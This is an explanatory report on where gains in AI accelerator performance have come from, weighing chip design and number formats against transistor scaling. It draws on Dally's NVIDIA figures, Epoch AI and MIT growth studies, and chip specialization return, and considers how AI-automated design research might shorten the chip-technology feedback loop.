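# Chip architecture and number formats as a source of AI hardware gains that needs fewer physical experiments

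## Why might better chip design need fewer physical experiments than better transistors?

AI accelerators are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Accelerators have become faster partly because manufacturers have improved transistors, the electronic switches that make up a chip, and partly because designers have found better ways to use the transistors available. A new transistor must be manufactured before anyone can measure it, while a new chip design can first be tested in a simulator. This difference matters for forecasting AI progress because AI systems may soon do much of this research, and waiting for a factory would delay them more than waiting for a simulator.

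### What an accelerator does

*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, describes a TPU as a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. An AI model stores what it has learned in large matrices, which are tables of numbers, and running the model consists mostly of multiplying them by other matrices that represent the text or image being processed. Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix produces M × N entries, each of which takes K multiplications and about as many additions, so NVIDIA counts the job as 2 × M × N × K operations. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 137 billion operations.

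Peak throughput is the most operations per second that a chip can perform. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the multiplication above takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists twice that rate, but the chip can reach it only with structured sparsity, where zeros fall in a fixed pattern that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications.

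Delivered throughput is the rate a real workload achieves. It is lower than the peak, commonly because of limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from and write to its off-chip memory. An H100 can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it must perform about 300 operations for every byte it moves to reach its peak. *How To Scale Your Model* gives an extreme case in its chapter "All About Rooflines". Multiplying two long lists of 16-bit numbers entry by entry and adding up the results takes only half an operation per byte. At that ratio, an H100 could manage fewer than 2 trillion operations per second, under 0.2% of its peak, and adding multipliers would not help. Large matrix multiplications do far better because the chip uses each number many times once it has loaded it. The textbook reports that in practice H100s and the newer B200s usually reach 80–85% of their claimed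 peak, and TPUs closer to 95%.

Whole training runs reach an even smaller share of peak throughput. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that training on a collection of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, when engineers regard 35–50% as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported this figure, and some of the reports were wrong. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54% while counters on the chips showed 26%. Most headline figures for accelerators are peaks, and a new design that doubles peak throughput does not necessarily double the useful work a chip does.

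### Process nodes and transistor scaling

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Manufacturers name each node by a length, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The name used to give the length of the transistor's gate, the part that controls the flow of current. Around 2000, it became physically difficult to keep shrinking everything, so engineers found other ways to pack transistors more densely. The industry kept using ever-smaller numbers, which are now safest to read as labels. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*, for example, 7 nm transistors have gates 15 nm long.

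Transistor scaling improves chips by making transistors smaller, faster or less power-hungry. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, publishes figures for its recent processes in *Optimized for Mobile and AI*. Its N2P process, a version of the 2 nm node, offers 18% more speed than the 3 nm process N3E at the same power, or 36% less power at the same speed, with 1.15 times the chip density. The power saving allows about 1.6 times as many operations per unit of energy. TSMC targets a smaller gain for the next process, A16, with 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power than N2P. These steps also take time. The first 2 nm process entered volume production in 2025, and TSMC has scheduled commercial production of A14, a later process, for 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026).

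A design-side gain is an improvement from changing what a chip does with its transistors, with the manufacturing process held fixed. The clearest examples come from comparisons within a single chip, since all of its parts are made with the same process. Google's TPU v5e performs 197 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 394 trillion on 8-bit ones. On the H100, each processor block performs 256 operations per clock cycle in its general-purpose units and 4,096 in its tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Part of that gap arises because the numbers in the tensor cores are half as long. Shorter numbers are less precise, and a tensor core is useful only for matrix multiplication. Still, factors of 2 and 16 are large compared with what a new process node offers, so it is worth measuring how much of the historical improvement came from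 design.

Some chip designers already expect to rely more on such changes. In a 2025 talk, Norm Jouppi, an engineer who works on Google's TPUs, said that lithographic scaling, the shrinking of the patterns that factories print on silicon, was nearing its end. He later listed shorter number formats as a way to cut the memory, computation and energy needed to serve large language models, provided the models remain accurate.

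### Wafers and simulators

Most chip designers work with a manufacturing process that someone else has already developed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Winning The Global Race For Semiconductor Technology With Virtual Fabrication* points out that developing a process takes different engineers with different skills. Those engineers learn largely by making wafers, the silicon discs on which factories build chips.

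*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes this work from inside Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories. Manufacturing a chip takes hundreds of steps, and nearly half of them use a plasma to etch material away or deposit it. Each plasma step needs a recipe that sets the pressure, temperature, power and gas flows. There may be trillions of possible combinations. Since one test costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, machine time and electron microscopy, engineers typically try only about a hundred, which they choose using experience and intuition.

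To test whether algorithms could choose better, the Lam researchers built a game around a simulated etching machine and charged players realistic prices. The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. Three standard search algorithms, which started with no knowledge of etching, beat that in 13 of 300 attempts. The best result, a median cost of $52,000, came from having the engineer do the early exploration and an algorithm do the fine-tuning. An AI system that has read the etching literature might now take over the engineer's share, which the algorithms of 2023 could not do, but it would still have to buy data. Kanarik and colleagues argue that the physics near any new target is irregular enough that process engineers will always need fresh measurements there.

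That covers one recipe for one step. To ready a whole process, a manufacturer runs test wafers through the full sequence, measures them, changes something and starts again. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor Process Development* estimates that each cycle takes three months and costs $45–50 million, and that a process needs 8 to 12 cycles. That comes to two to three years and roughly $360–600 million. These figures are a rough guide, because they describe an older type of transistor than the one in TSMC's 2 nm process, and because the article promotes software that would replace some of the cycles, so its author had a reason to emphasize the expense.

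They do allow a useful calculation, though. Two of the three months go to processing the wafers, and the remaining month goes to measuring the results and deciding what to change. Suppose AI shrank that last month to nothing. The cycle would still take two months, so the work would go only 1.5 times as fast. More generally, if physical trials take up a fraction *p* of the time and AI does everything else *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

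1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/*p*, however large *s* becomes. Here *p* is two-thirds. To do better than 1.5, AI would have to reduce the number of cycles or shorten the trials themselves.

Simulation might well reduce the number of physical experiments needed for better transistors too. SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, has promoted "virtual fabrication" software that can run the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days. The contrast with chip design is therefore one of degree. But engineers must calibrate process simulators against real wafers, as Kanarik and colleagues did with theirs, and such measurements are scarcest for a process that nobody has run before.

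A chip architect has less to learn from physical experiments because the manufacturing process already exists and the behaviour of its transistors is known. The open questions concern arrangement: how many multipliers to include, how much memory to put beside them, and in what order to move the data. A program can simulate a proposed arrangement cycle by cycle and calculate how long a given AI model would take to run on it. Architects normally test their choices this way before anyone pays for manufacture, according to *The Role of Advanced Computer Architectures in Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Workloads* (2025).

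Detailed simulators can take days or weeks to evaluate one design, so architects examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, according to *GenAI for Systems* (2026). But the constraint here is computing power, and an AI company can add computers and run many simulations in parallel. It can also search more efficiently. In *AgentDSE*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a general-purpose coding agent run the search. Between simulations, a language model reasoned about bottlenecks and data reuse. The agent found competitive or better designs with up to 100 times fewer simulator runs than conventional methods, which typically need tens of thousands. The tasks included fitting neural networks to accelerators and designing hardware and software together. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) describes a related method that discards weak candidates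 before simulating them.

Better chip design still depends on manufacturing. A simulation of a chip can be inaccurate, and mistakes become expensive at tape-out, when the designers send the finished design to be manufactured. But an architect can do much more of the trial and error before manufacturing than a process engineer can.

### The argument and the three feedback loops

Put together, the case for expecting design to speed up first goes as follows:

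1. AI systems may soon do much of the thinking in chip research.
2. Research also involves waiting for trials. As the thinking gets faster, the waiting takes up more of the total time and limits the speed-up.
3. Chip design involves less waiting for physical trials than process development does.
4. So the same amount of automated research effort would probably speed up design-side gains before it sped up transistor scaling by as much.

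The setting for this argument comes from work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, ask how AI progress might accelerate once AI systems do the work of improving AI. They distinguish three feedback loops:

- **Software.** AI systems find better training algorithms, data and other techniques, which produce better AI systems, which find still better techniques.
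- **Chip technology.** AI systems do the research of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print patterns on wafers. The same number of factories then produces better chips, and these run more and better AI researchers.
- **Chip production.** AI systems and robots build more factories and so make more chips.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, chip technology next and chip production last. The time lags get longer in the same order, so somebody who wanted fast progress would begin with software. As those gains ran out, they would turn to whatever had the next-shortest delay. The paper's example is "hardware design by NVIDIA that doesn't require refitting chip factories". An appendix adds that chip design has a much faster turnaround than ASML's research, because ASML's improved machines have to be built and installed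 in factories before they can improve any chips.

The time each round of a feedback loop takes may matter a great deal. In the mathematical model in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. Design research would shorten the chip technology loop by avoiding wafer cycles and new factory equipment. The loop would still be slower than software's, since a factory has to make the new chips and a better design doesn't improve chips already in use.

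Davidson and colleagues define chip technology as cognitive work, and in a companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, they count it as "virtual" and infer that better AI leads straightforwardly to better chips. This is in some tension with their main essay, where they caution that "hardware R&D experiments must be done in the physical world", which makes it harder to give an AI system automatic feedback on whether it has done a task well. The caution applies fully to an etching recipe but much less to the early stages of chip architecture, where a simulator can supply the feedback. The coding agent of Wang and colleagues depended on feedback of this kind.

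Their other reasons for expecting delay favour design less clearly. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, so these companies have little of it to train models on. The tasks are also more varied than those in software. Both problems seem to apply as much to chip architecture as to process engineering, and simulators solve neither.

The whole argument therefore depends on three questions that cannot be settled with simulators. The first is how much design has contributed to past gains. If better transistors account for most of the improvement, faster design research would speed up only a minor contributor. The second is how much of the work AI can take over, including the parts that are hard to score automatically, and how much improvement each increase in research effort then produces. The third is how much further design can improve.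 For example, going from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones leaves only two more halvings before a single bit.

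## How much of the improvement in AI chips is credited to design?

Estimates of design's share of the improvement in AI chips since 2012 range from about half to nearly nine-tenths. Much of the disagreement comes from analysts' different choices about which number formats to compare and whether to credit a new manufacturing process for the energy it saves or for the extra transistors it supplies.

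### Splitting a thousandfold gain

The best-known estimate comes from Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared two of the company's GPUs, the K20X from 2012 and the H100. The K20X had a peak throughput of 3.94 trillion operations per second. He gave the H100 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times as many, and attributed the gain to four causes:

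- Number formats, about 16×. The K20X did its AI work in 32-bit numbers, while the H100 can use 8-bit ones, which need less circuitry and energy to multiply.
- Complex instructions, about 12.5×. A single instruction on a newer chip sets off many multiplications, so less energy goes on fetching and decoding instructions. Tensor cores carry out the largest of these instructions.
- Manufacturing process, about 2.5×. NVIDIA moved from a 28 nm process to a 5 nm one.
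- Structured sparsity, about 2×.

The four factors multiply to exactly 1,000, so the fairest way to compare them is to count doublings. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. Number formats supplied 4 of them (about 40%), complex instructions 3.6 (37%), the process 1.3 (13%) and sparsity 1 (10%). On this account, design, which covers every factor except the process, produced 87% of the improvement.

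People often call this rate of progress "Huang's law", after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* recounts that he spoke of "a new law" at a company conference in 2018. His example then was molecular simulation, not AI. NVIDIA's GPUs had sped up these simulations 25-fold in five years, whereas he expected a tenfold gain from Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors per chip. The magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the name, and NVIDIA now uses it for peak AI throughput. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's write-up of Dally's talk for NVIDIA, presents the thousandfold gain as an example of the law.

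A year later, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which peaks at 20,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, about 5,000 times the K20X's figure. The shorter format raised the number-format factor to 32, and the process factor rose to 3. The paper also added a factor of 2 for die area, the amount of silicon in the chip.

| Cause | K20X to H100 | Share | K20X to B200 | Share |
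|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Structured sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Die area | not counted | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | | 4,800× | |

The die-area factor accounts for NVIDIA selling two dies, each as large as a factory can print, as one B200. Dally said of this, "We kind of cheated a little bit," in a 2026 talk at the National University of Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*). Joining the dies took engineering, but most of the gain comes from using more silicon. It therefore makes sense to count it separately from both better processes and better use of transistors, which leaves design with 79% of the later total.

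### What the endpoints measure

Dally's chart labels its vertical axis as 8-bit integer operations, but the K20X's figure is its rate for 32-bit numbers on general-purpose units. The H100's figure is for 8-bit numbers on tensor cores and includes the speedup from sparsity. Another of Dally's slides lists the H100 at 2,000 trillion operations without sparsity and 4,000 trillion with it. A model whose matrices lack the required pattern of zeros would therefore gain a factor of 500, not 1,000. The chart also includes sparsity in its figure of 1,248 trillion for the A100, the GPU before the H100. A 2022 version of the slides, hosted by the computing society ACM, also gives the A100's figure without sparsity, 624 trillion.

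A fairer test compares the same two chips in several ways. The table sets the H100's peak figures against the K20X's 3.94 trillion operations per second. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the H100's peak in each format without sparsity. Epoch AI's later dataset supplies the figure for general-purpose units, and Dally's slides supply the one with sparsity. The last column spreads each gain over ten years.

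| What the H100 is doing | Peak (trillion per second) | Gain over K20X | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, general-purpose units | 67 | 17× | 33% |
| TF32 (19-bit numbers), tensor cores | 495 | 126× | 62% |
| 16-bit numbers, tensor cores | 990 | 251× | 74% |
| 8-bit numbers, tensor cores | 1,980 | 503× | 86% |
| 8-bit numbers, tensor cores, sparsity | 4,000 | 1,015× | 100% |

Only the first row compares the same type of unit doing the same arithmetic. The general-purpose units became 17 times faster at 32-bit arithmetic, and the remaining factor of about 60 is the difference between the slowest and fastest ways of using the same H100.

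The table also casts doubt on how Dally divided the credit between number formats and complex instructions. He said in Singapore that halving the length of a number cuts the energy of multiplying it to about a quarter, so going from 32 bits to 8 is worth a factor of 16. But on the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 only doubles peak throughput. If each halving counted as one doubling, number formats would account for a factor of 4, and complex instructions would have to account for a factor of 50 to keep the total the same. The 40% credited to number formats is therefore less certain than it looks, though design's overall share would not change, since both are design changes.

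All of these figures are for peak throughput. Dally's slides include one comparison of delivered throughput, from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of standard models. NVIDIA's results improved by up to 6.7 times over the two and a half years between the first A100 entries and an early H100. Better software had made the A100 itself up to 2.5 times faster. If both maximums come from the same task, the new chip contributed a factor of about 2.7, somewhat less than the 3.2 between the peaks on Dally's chart. His account leaves out software, although it produced nearly half of this gain.

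### What the newer transistors supplied

NVIDIA says the H100 has over 80 billion transistors, about 11 times the 7.1 billion that Nyland and Jones (2012) give for the K20X in *Inside Kepler*. Yet Dally credited the manufacturing process with a factor of only 2.5.

He explained the choice in his Singapore talk, saying he had judged the process by performance per watt. He estimated a threefold improvement from the 28 nm process to the 4 nm process, although their names suggest a sevenfold one. As a check, he cited the metal pitch, the spacing of the wires on a chip, which shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

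Metal pitch is a length, however, and shrinking every length on a chip to a third would fit nine times as many transistors into the same area. The actual increase was close to that. The H100 has 7.6 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the K20X, calculated from a table of transistor counts and die sizes in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. Its die is also about 1.5 times as large, which Dally's first account did not include as a separate factor.

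If all the extra transistors are credited to the process and the larger die, those two account for 3.5 of the ten doublings. The other 6.5 come from a roughly 90-fold increase in operations per transistor, and design's share falls from 87% to about 65%. Similarly, the B200 has 208 billion transistors, 29 times as many as the K20X, but the later account attributes only a factor of 6 to process and die area combined. Counting transistors instead raises their share of the gain from 21% to about 40%.

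Tensor cores make it hard to choose between these accounts because they are a design idea that also takes up silicon. An engineer adding them to the K20X would have had to remove something else, whereas the designers of later chips had billions more transistors to use. Dally's account credits design with the entire result, while a simple transistor count implies that throughput would have risen in proportion to the added transistors even without new design ideas. Separating the two effects properly requires comparing designs with the same number of transistors, which some studies have tried to do.

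Energy efficiency provides another check on Dally's factors. He reported that performance per watt rose 1,250-fold between the K20X and the B200, a quarter of the increase in performance, so the B200 must draw about four times as much power. A larger die does not reduce the energy used per operation, so the factors other than die area should multiply to 1,250, but they multiply to 2,400. About one doubling therefore seems to have come from using more power per unit of silicon area, which isn't in his list. His process factor of 3 still accounts for about 15% of the doublings in performance per watt, close to the 13% in his own account.

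### Growth rates across many chips

A comparison of two chips chosen by NVIDIA can give only a rough trend, whereas Epoch AI's dataset covers accelerators from many companies. For 16-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI found that performance grew 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, with a similar trend for 32-bit arithmetic. It attributes the growth to rising transistor counts and other manufacturing improvements, and to specialised design, so even this rate includes some gain from design.

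The rate of improvement does not seem to depend much on designing chips for AI. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI compared 47 accelerators used in notable AI experiments with 1,948 other GPUs. The AI accelerators were faster at any given time, but 32-bit performance improved at nearly the same rate in both groups.

Tensor cores and shorter formats come on top of that trend. Epoch AI compared them with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on general-purpose units and found average gains of about:

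- 6× for TF32, a 19-bit format that NVIDIA developed as a substitute for FP32;
- 11× for 16-bit numbers on tensor cores;
- 13× for 8-bit integers on tensor cores.

An elevenfold gain equals about eight years of progress at the ordinary rate. The 2023 study had slightly lower averages for the first two, 5× and 8×, and the same 13× for 8-bit integers. According to the study, shorter numbers were only partly responsible, because the chips also had new matrix instructions and better ways of handling data. The gains also vary widely between chips. Epoch AI's newer analysis puts the H100's gain for 8-bit integers at 59×, but this appears to count sparsity. The figures in its table give about 30×, as did Epoch's 2023 study.

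Epoch AI concludes that tensor cores and the new formats account for about half of the performance improvement since their introduction. This is much lower than Dally's 87%, partly because the other half, ordinary growth in arithmetic performance, includes every improvement in general-purpose units, whatever its cause.

A group at MIT FutureTech found faster growth by looking only at the chips that dominate AI work. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 of them, from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each measure,

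Y = αe^(βt)

where *Y* is the measure, such as peak 16-bit throughput, *t* is the year, and α and β are constants that the regression estimates. Yearly growth is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For 16-bit arithmetic they found growth of 62.3% a year, which means doubling every 1.43 years. For 32-bit arithmetic the figures were 51.4% and 1.67 years. Counting sparsity would add about 10 percentage points to each growth rate.

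Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their 16-bit rate is so much higher than Epoch AI's 36%. First, Epoch AI's trend is based on about 170 devices, many of them seldom used for AI. Second, Epoch AI analyses tensor cores separately from general-purpose units, whereas the MIT group uses whichever gives a chip its highest throughput in the format. They argue that the two kinds of unit compete for space on the chip, so a designer can shrink one to enlarge the other. NVIDIA did this in the B300, a 2025 GPU with very little 64-bit hardware, which scientific simulations need but AI does not.

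A weakness of this approach is that neither series stays within one format. NVIDIA's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit performance for the earlier chips. They argue that this is accurate because those chips handled 16-bit numbers through software emulation. But it means that the arrival of 16-bit hardware appears as growth in 16-bit performance. On the P100, the first GPU with that hardware, general-purpose units ran 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 32-bit. Spreading that doubling evenly over the 18 years and removing it would lower the growth rate from 62% to about 56%. Similarly, the 32-bit series uses TF32 performance from 2020, although TF32 numbers have only 19 bits.

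The series still mixes formats far less than Huang's law does. NVIDIA's 2024 version of the law starts with the P100 at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second and ends with the B200 at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, counting sparsity. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this is nearly double the fastest rate they found, 73% a year for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity. They consider the law questionable for describing past progress and plainly wrong for forecasting, because number formats cannot keep getting shorter.

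Comparing the two chips in the same number format supports their objection. Epoch AI lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, 116 times the P100's figure. That is growth of 81% a year, so the 4-bit format and sparsity explain most of the excess. Counting only one of the B200's two dies would reduce the rate to about 66%.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

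Raw performance overstates progress for a buyer if each new chip also costs more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that release prices rose 14.8% a year across NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs. After accounting for price, 16-bit performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year, doubling roughly every two years, and 32-bit performance per dollar grew 31.3% a year. These estimates are less certain than those for performance because NVIDIA seldom publishes official prices for its top datacenter GPUs, large customers negotiate their own, and the researchers had to leave out about a third of the chips. The prices are also not adjusted for inflation, and they reflect what buyers are willing to pay as well as what the chips cost to make.

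Rated power rose only 4.6% a year, so performance per watt grew almost as fast as performance itself. Power rose this slowly partly because a standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 watts. The most powerful chips now exceed this limit. The best GPU of 2007 was rated at 171 watts, and the best of 2025 at 1,100 watts.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, for the best GPU of each year, performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 68.7% a year and performance per watt grew 55.4%, while price rose 22.7% and power use 8.6%. The top chips therefore improved faster than the rest in raw performance partly because they became larger, used more power and cost more. A gain from design alone should raise performance per watt or per transistor, not only performance per chip.

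### Putting the estimates on the same footing

The underlying growth rates are similar. General-purpose 32-bit performance grew 33% a year between the K20X and the H100, while Epoch AI found 36% for 16-bit arithmetic and a similar rate for 32-bit. Most of the difference between Epoch AI's and the MIT group's rates also disappears when both include tensor cores. Epoch AI's average gain of 11× from 16-bit tensor cores, spread over 18 years, adds about 14% a year. Compounded with 36%, that gives 55%, compared with the MIT group's 62%. The remaining difference may be because NVIDIA's GPUs improved faster than the average chip in Epoch AI's dataset.

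Epoch AI's estimate that about half of the improvement came from tensor cores and new formats also fits Dally's two chips. Without sparsity, the H100 is about 500 times as fast as the K20X. Faster general-purpose arithmetic contributed a factor of 17, and tensor cores with shorter numbers contributed a factor of 30, or 55% of the doublings. With sparsity, that share rises to 59%. If new processes and larger dies are credited with every added transistor, design accounts for about 61% of the doublings without sparsity and 65% with it.

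Dally's 87% is the outlier because he judged new manufacturing processes by energy. That may be the right measure for a company whose datacenters are short of electricity. A company that has enough power but too few chips would care more about how much computing it gets from each wafer, and by that measure new processes' denser transistors have contributed much more than Dally's factor of 2.5 suggests.

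On all of these measures, design accounts for at least about half of the improvement, so faster design research would speed up a major source of progress. However, design has contributed less steadily than transistor scaling. NVIDIA introduced 16-bit hardware in 2016, tensor cores in 2017 and structured sparsity in 2020, and each produced a one-time jump. A growth rate fitted to these jumps describes the past well enough, but it gives little reason to expect more jumps at the same pace.

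## What does design contribute when the transistors are held fixed?

Dividing up a past gain doesn't show how much faster chips would have become if transistors had never improved. Two studies of this question seem to reach opposite conclusions. One, from Princeton University, found that specialised chips owe most of their progress to better transistors. The other argued that better transistors now contribute surprisingly little to AI performance, and that a good enough design made on an old manufacturing process could outperform NVIDIA's GPUs made on newer ones.

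### Chip specialization return

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, defined a measure they called chip specialization return, or CSR. It compares a new chip with an older one that does the same job:

CSR = total gain / gain expected from the transistors

Suppose a new chip decodes video eight times as fast as an old one. If it has four times as many transistors, and they run at the same speed, the expected gain is 4 and the CSR is 2. A CSR of 1 means that the new chip uses its transistors as well as the old one did. In a blog post for SIGARCH, the ACM's computer architecture group, Fuchs and Wentzlaff described CSR as a measure of how good a job the designers did with the transistors they had. CSR also rises with better algorithms, compilers and software libraries, so it measures design in a broad sense.

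The difficult part is estimating the expected gain, because manufacturers of specialised chips often don't disclose how many transistors they used. Fuchs and Wentzlaff built a model from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Its inputs are a chip's process node, die area, clock frequency and power limit. To estimate the transistor count, they fitted a curve to the datasheets:

transistors ≈ 4.99 billion × *D*^0.877

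Here *D* is the die area in square millimetres divided by the square of the node's nominal size in nanometres. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling *D* adds only about 84% more transistors. Other curves estimate how many of them a chip can run at once without exceeding its power limit. This limit greatly affects large chips. According to the model, an 800 mm² chip with 5 nm transistors could have about 1,000 times the throughput of a 25 mm² chip with 45 nm transistors, but an 800-watt limit would cut that to about 300 times.

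The curve treats a node's name as a length, although recent names are only labels. For a 5 nm chip of 840 mm², about the size of an H100, it predicts 109 billion transistors, but the H100 has about 80 billion. Overestimating the transistor count makes the CSR too low. The error is probably smaller for the chips Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied, which used nodes from 180 nm to 16 nm.

### Four histories

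They applied the measure to four tasks. The last column gives their forecast of how much further each would improve by the end of transistor scaling.

| Task | Nodes | Gain in performance | CSR | Forecast further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding on dedicated chips | 180–28 nm | 64× | below 1 for the fastest chips | 3–130× |
| Video games on GPUs | 65–16 nm | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× |
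| Neural networks on FPGAs | 28–20 nm | 24× and 9× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× |
| Bitcoin mining on dedicated chips | 130–16 nm | 510× | 1.7× | 2–20× |

The fastest video decoder, from 2017, processed 64 times as many pixels per second as the slowest, from 2006. But it had about 36 times as many transistors, and they were faster. Given the number and speed of its transistors, its design was slightly worse than the 2006 decoder's.

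Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared GPUs by their frame rates in 24 popular games. In the five games they reported in detail, frame rates rose 4.2- to 5.9-fold over six years, while CSR ranged from 0.95 to 1.44. The first GPU design on a new process node usually had a lower CSR than the last design on the old one. CSR then recovered as designers got used to the node. Designers still have work to do when CSR is flat, because extra transistors are useful only if someone finds a way to use them, and this gets harder as chips get larger.

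Bitcoin miners repeat one fixed calculation, a hash function, as often as possible. The best dedicated chips performed 510 times as many hashes per second per square millimetre as the first one. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 for design, or less than one of the roughly nine doublings. The best-known design trick, ASICBoost, gave a one-time improvement of 20%. Miners had made the big design gain earlier, when they stopped using general-purpose processors. Even the weakest dedicated chips performed roughly 1,000 times as well as a CPU.

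Neural networks were the exception. The chips here were FPGAs, whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, so many research groups could try different designs on much the same silicon. In a few years they sped up AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, by a factor of 24, and the larger VGG-16 by a factor of 9. CSR rose as much as sixfold for both. Part of this rise came from mathematics, such as one group's use of the Winograd transform, which reduces the number of multiplications that small image filters need. The fastest designs were faster because they used more of the FPGA, and they did not have the highest CSR. Design's share of the doublings in speed was therefore at most 56% for AlexNet and about 80% for VGG-16, which is what a sixfold rise in CSR would account for.

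### Why Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected a wall

A calculation can be drawn as a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries a result from one operation to the next. A chip can run independent operations at the same time, but the longest chain of dependent operations limits how soon it can finish. A designer could shorten that chain by replacing part of the graph with a table of precomputed answers, but each extra bit of input doubles the table's size. A table for multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs 65,536 entries, and one for two 16-bit numbers needs over 4 billion.

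Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that there is a limited number of good ways to fit a given calculation onto a given number of transistors. Once designers have found them, further gains require more transistors. The accelerator wall is their name for the point where better designs and additional transistors both run out. In simulations of 16 tasks on nodes from 45 nm to 5 nm, most of the extra speed came from doing more operations in parallel, which requires more transistors, so the chip specialization return (CSR) stayed low.

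Fuchs and Wentzlaff made the forecasts in the table by extending the trend of the best existing chips to 5 nm, which the industry's roadmap then treated as the last node. The low figures assume that performance grows with the logarithm of what the transistors can do, and the high figures assume that it grows in direct proportion to what they can do. The ranges are wide, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff considered neural networks especially hard to predict because they had only four years of data.

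Transistor scaling continued past 5 nm, and AI chips departed from the pattern seen in graphics. Peak operations per transistor rose 90-fold from the K20X to the H100, far above the chip specialization return (CSR) of 1.0–1.6 for GPUs in games. The 90-fold rise isn't itself a CSR, because it also reflects a faster clock, shorter numbers and sparsity.

### What better transistors are worth to an AI model

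*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, starts from the opposite end. It asks how much faster AI models would run if a manufacturer kept the design of a chip and changed only the process node. The researchers sorted the operations in AI models into three groups. Some are limited by arithmetic, some by memory bandwidth, and some by latency, meaning that they are too small or irregular to keep either the arithmetic units or the memory busy. The overall speedup is then

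1 / (*b*/*B* + *c*/*C* + *l*/*L*)

where *b*, *c* and *l* are the shares of running time limited by bandwidth, computation and latency, and *B*, *C* and *L* are the speedups of each group.

The main example is a move from 12 nm to 3 nm on a die of about 800 mm²:

- *B* is 1. A 12 nm chip can use the same off-chip memory as a 3 nm one, so the new node does nothing for these operations.
- *C* is 14.5. The same area holds 6.7 times as much arithmetic circuitry, which runs 2.165 times as fast.
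- *L* is about 2.6, the square root of 6.7. The researchers also tried other powers, which made little difference.

For language models, they put 26% of the time down to bandwidth, 64% to computation and 10% to latency:

1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The arithmetic gets 14.5 times faster but the model only 2.9 times faster, because the time spent waiting for memory doesn't change. Even infinitely fast arithmetic couldn't make the model more than 3.4 times faster. A conventional reading of Moore's law would suggest an 8× gain over three generations, but moving from 7 nm to 3 nm gives a language model a gain of only 1.45×. For the typical MLPerf task, the gains are 2.1× from 12 nm and 1.3× from 7 nm.

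The researchers checked the formula against two real GPUs, the V100 from 2017 and the A100 from 2020. It predicted that the A100 would run BERT, a language model from Google, 2.3 times as fast as the V100, and the measured speedup was 2.1 times. It overestimated the speedup for most of the other tasks, with the largest error on a recommendation system, where it predicted 1.8 times and the measured speedup was 1.2 times.

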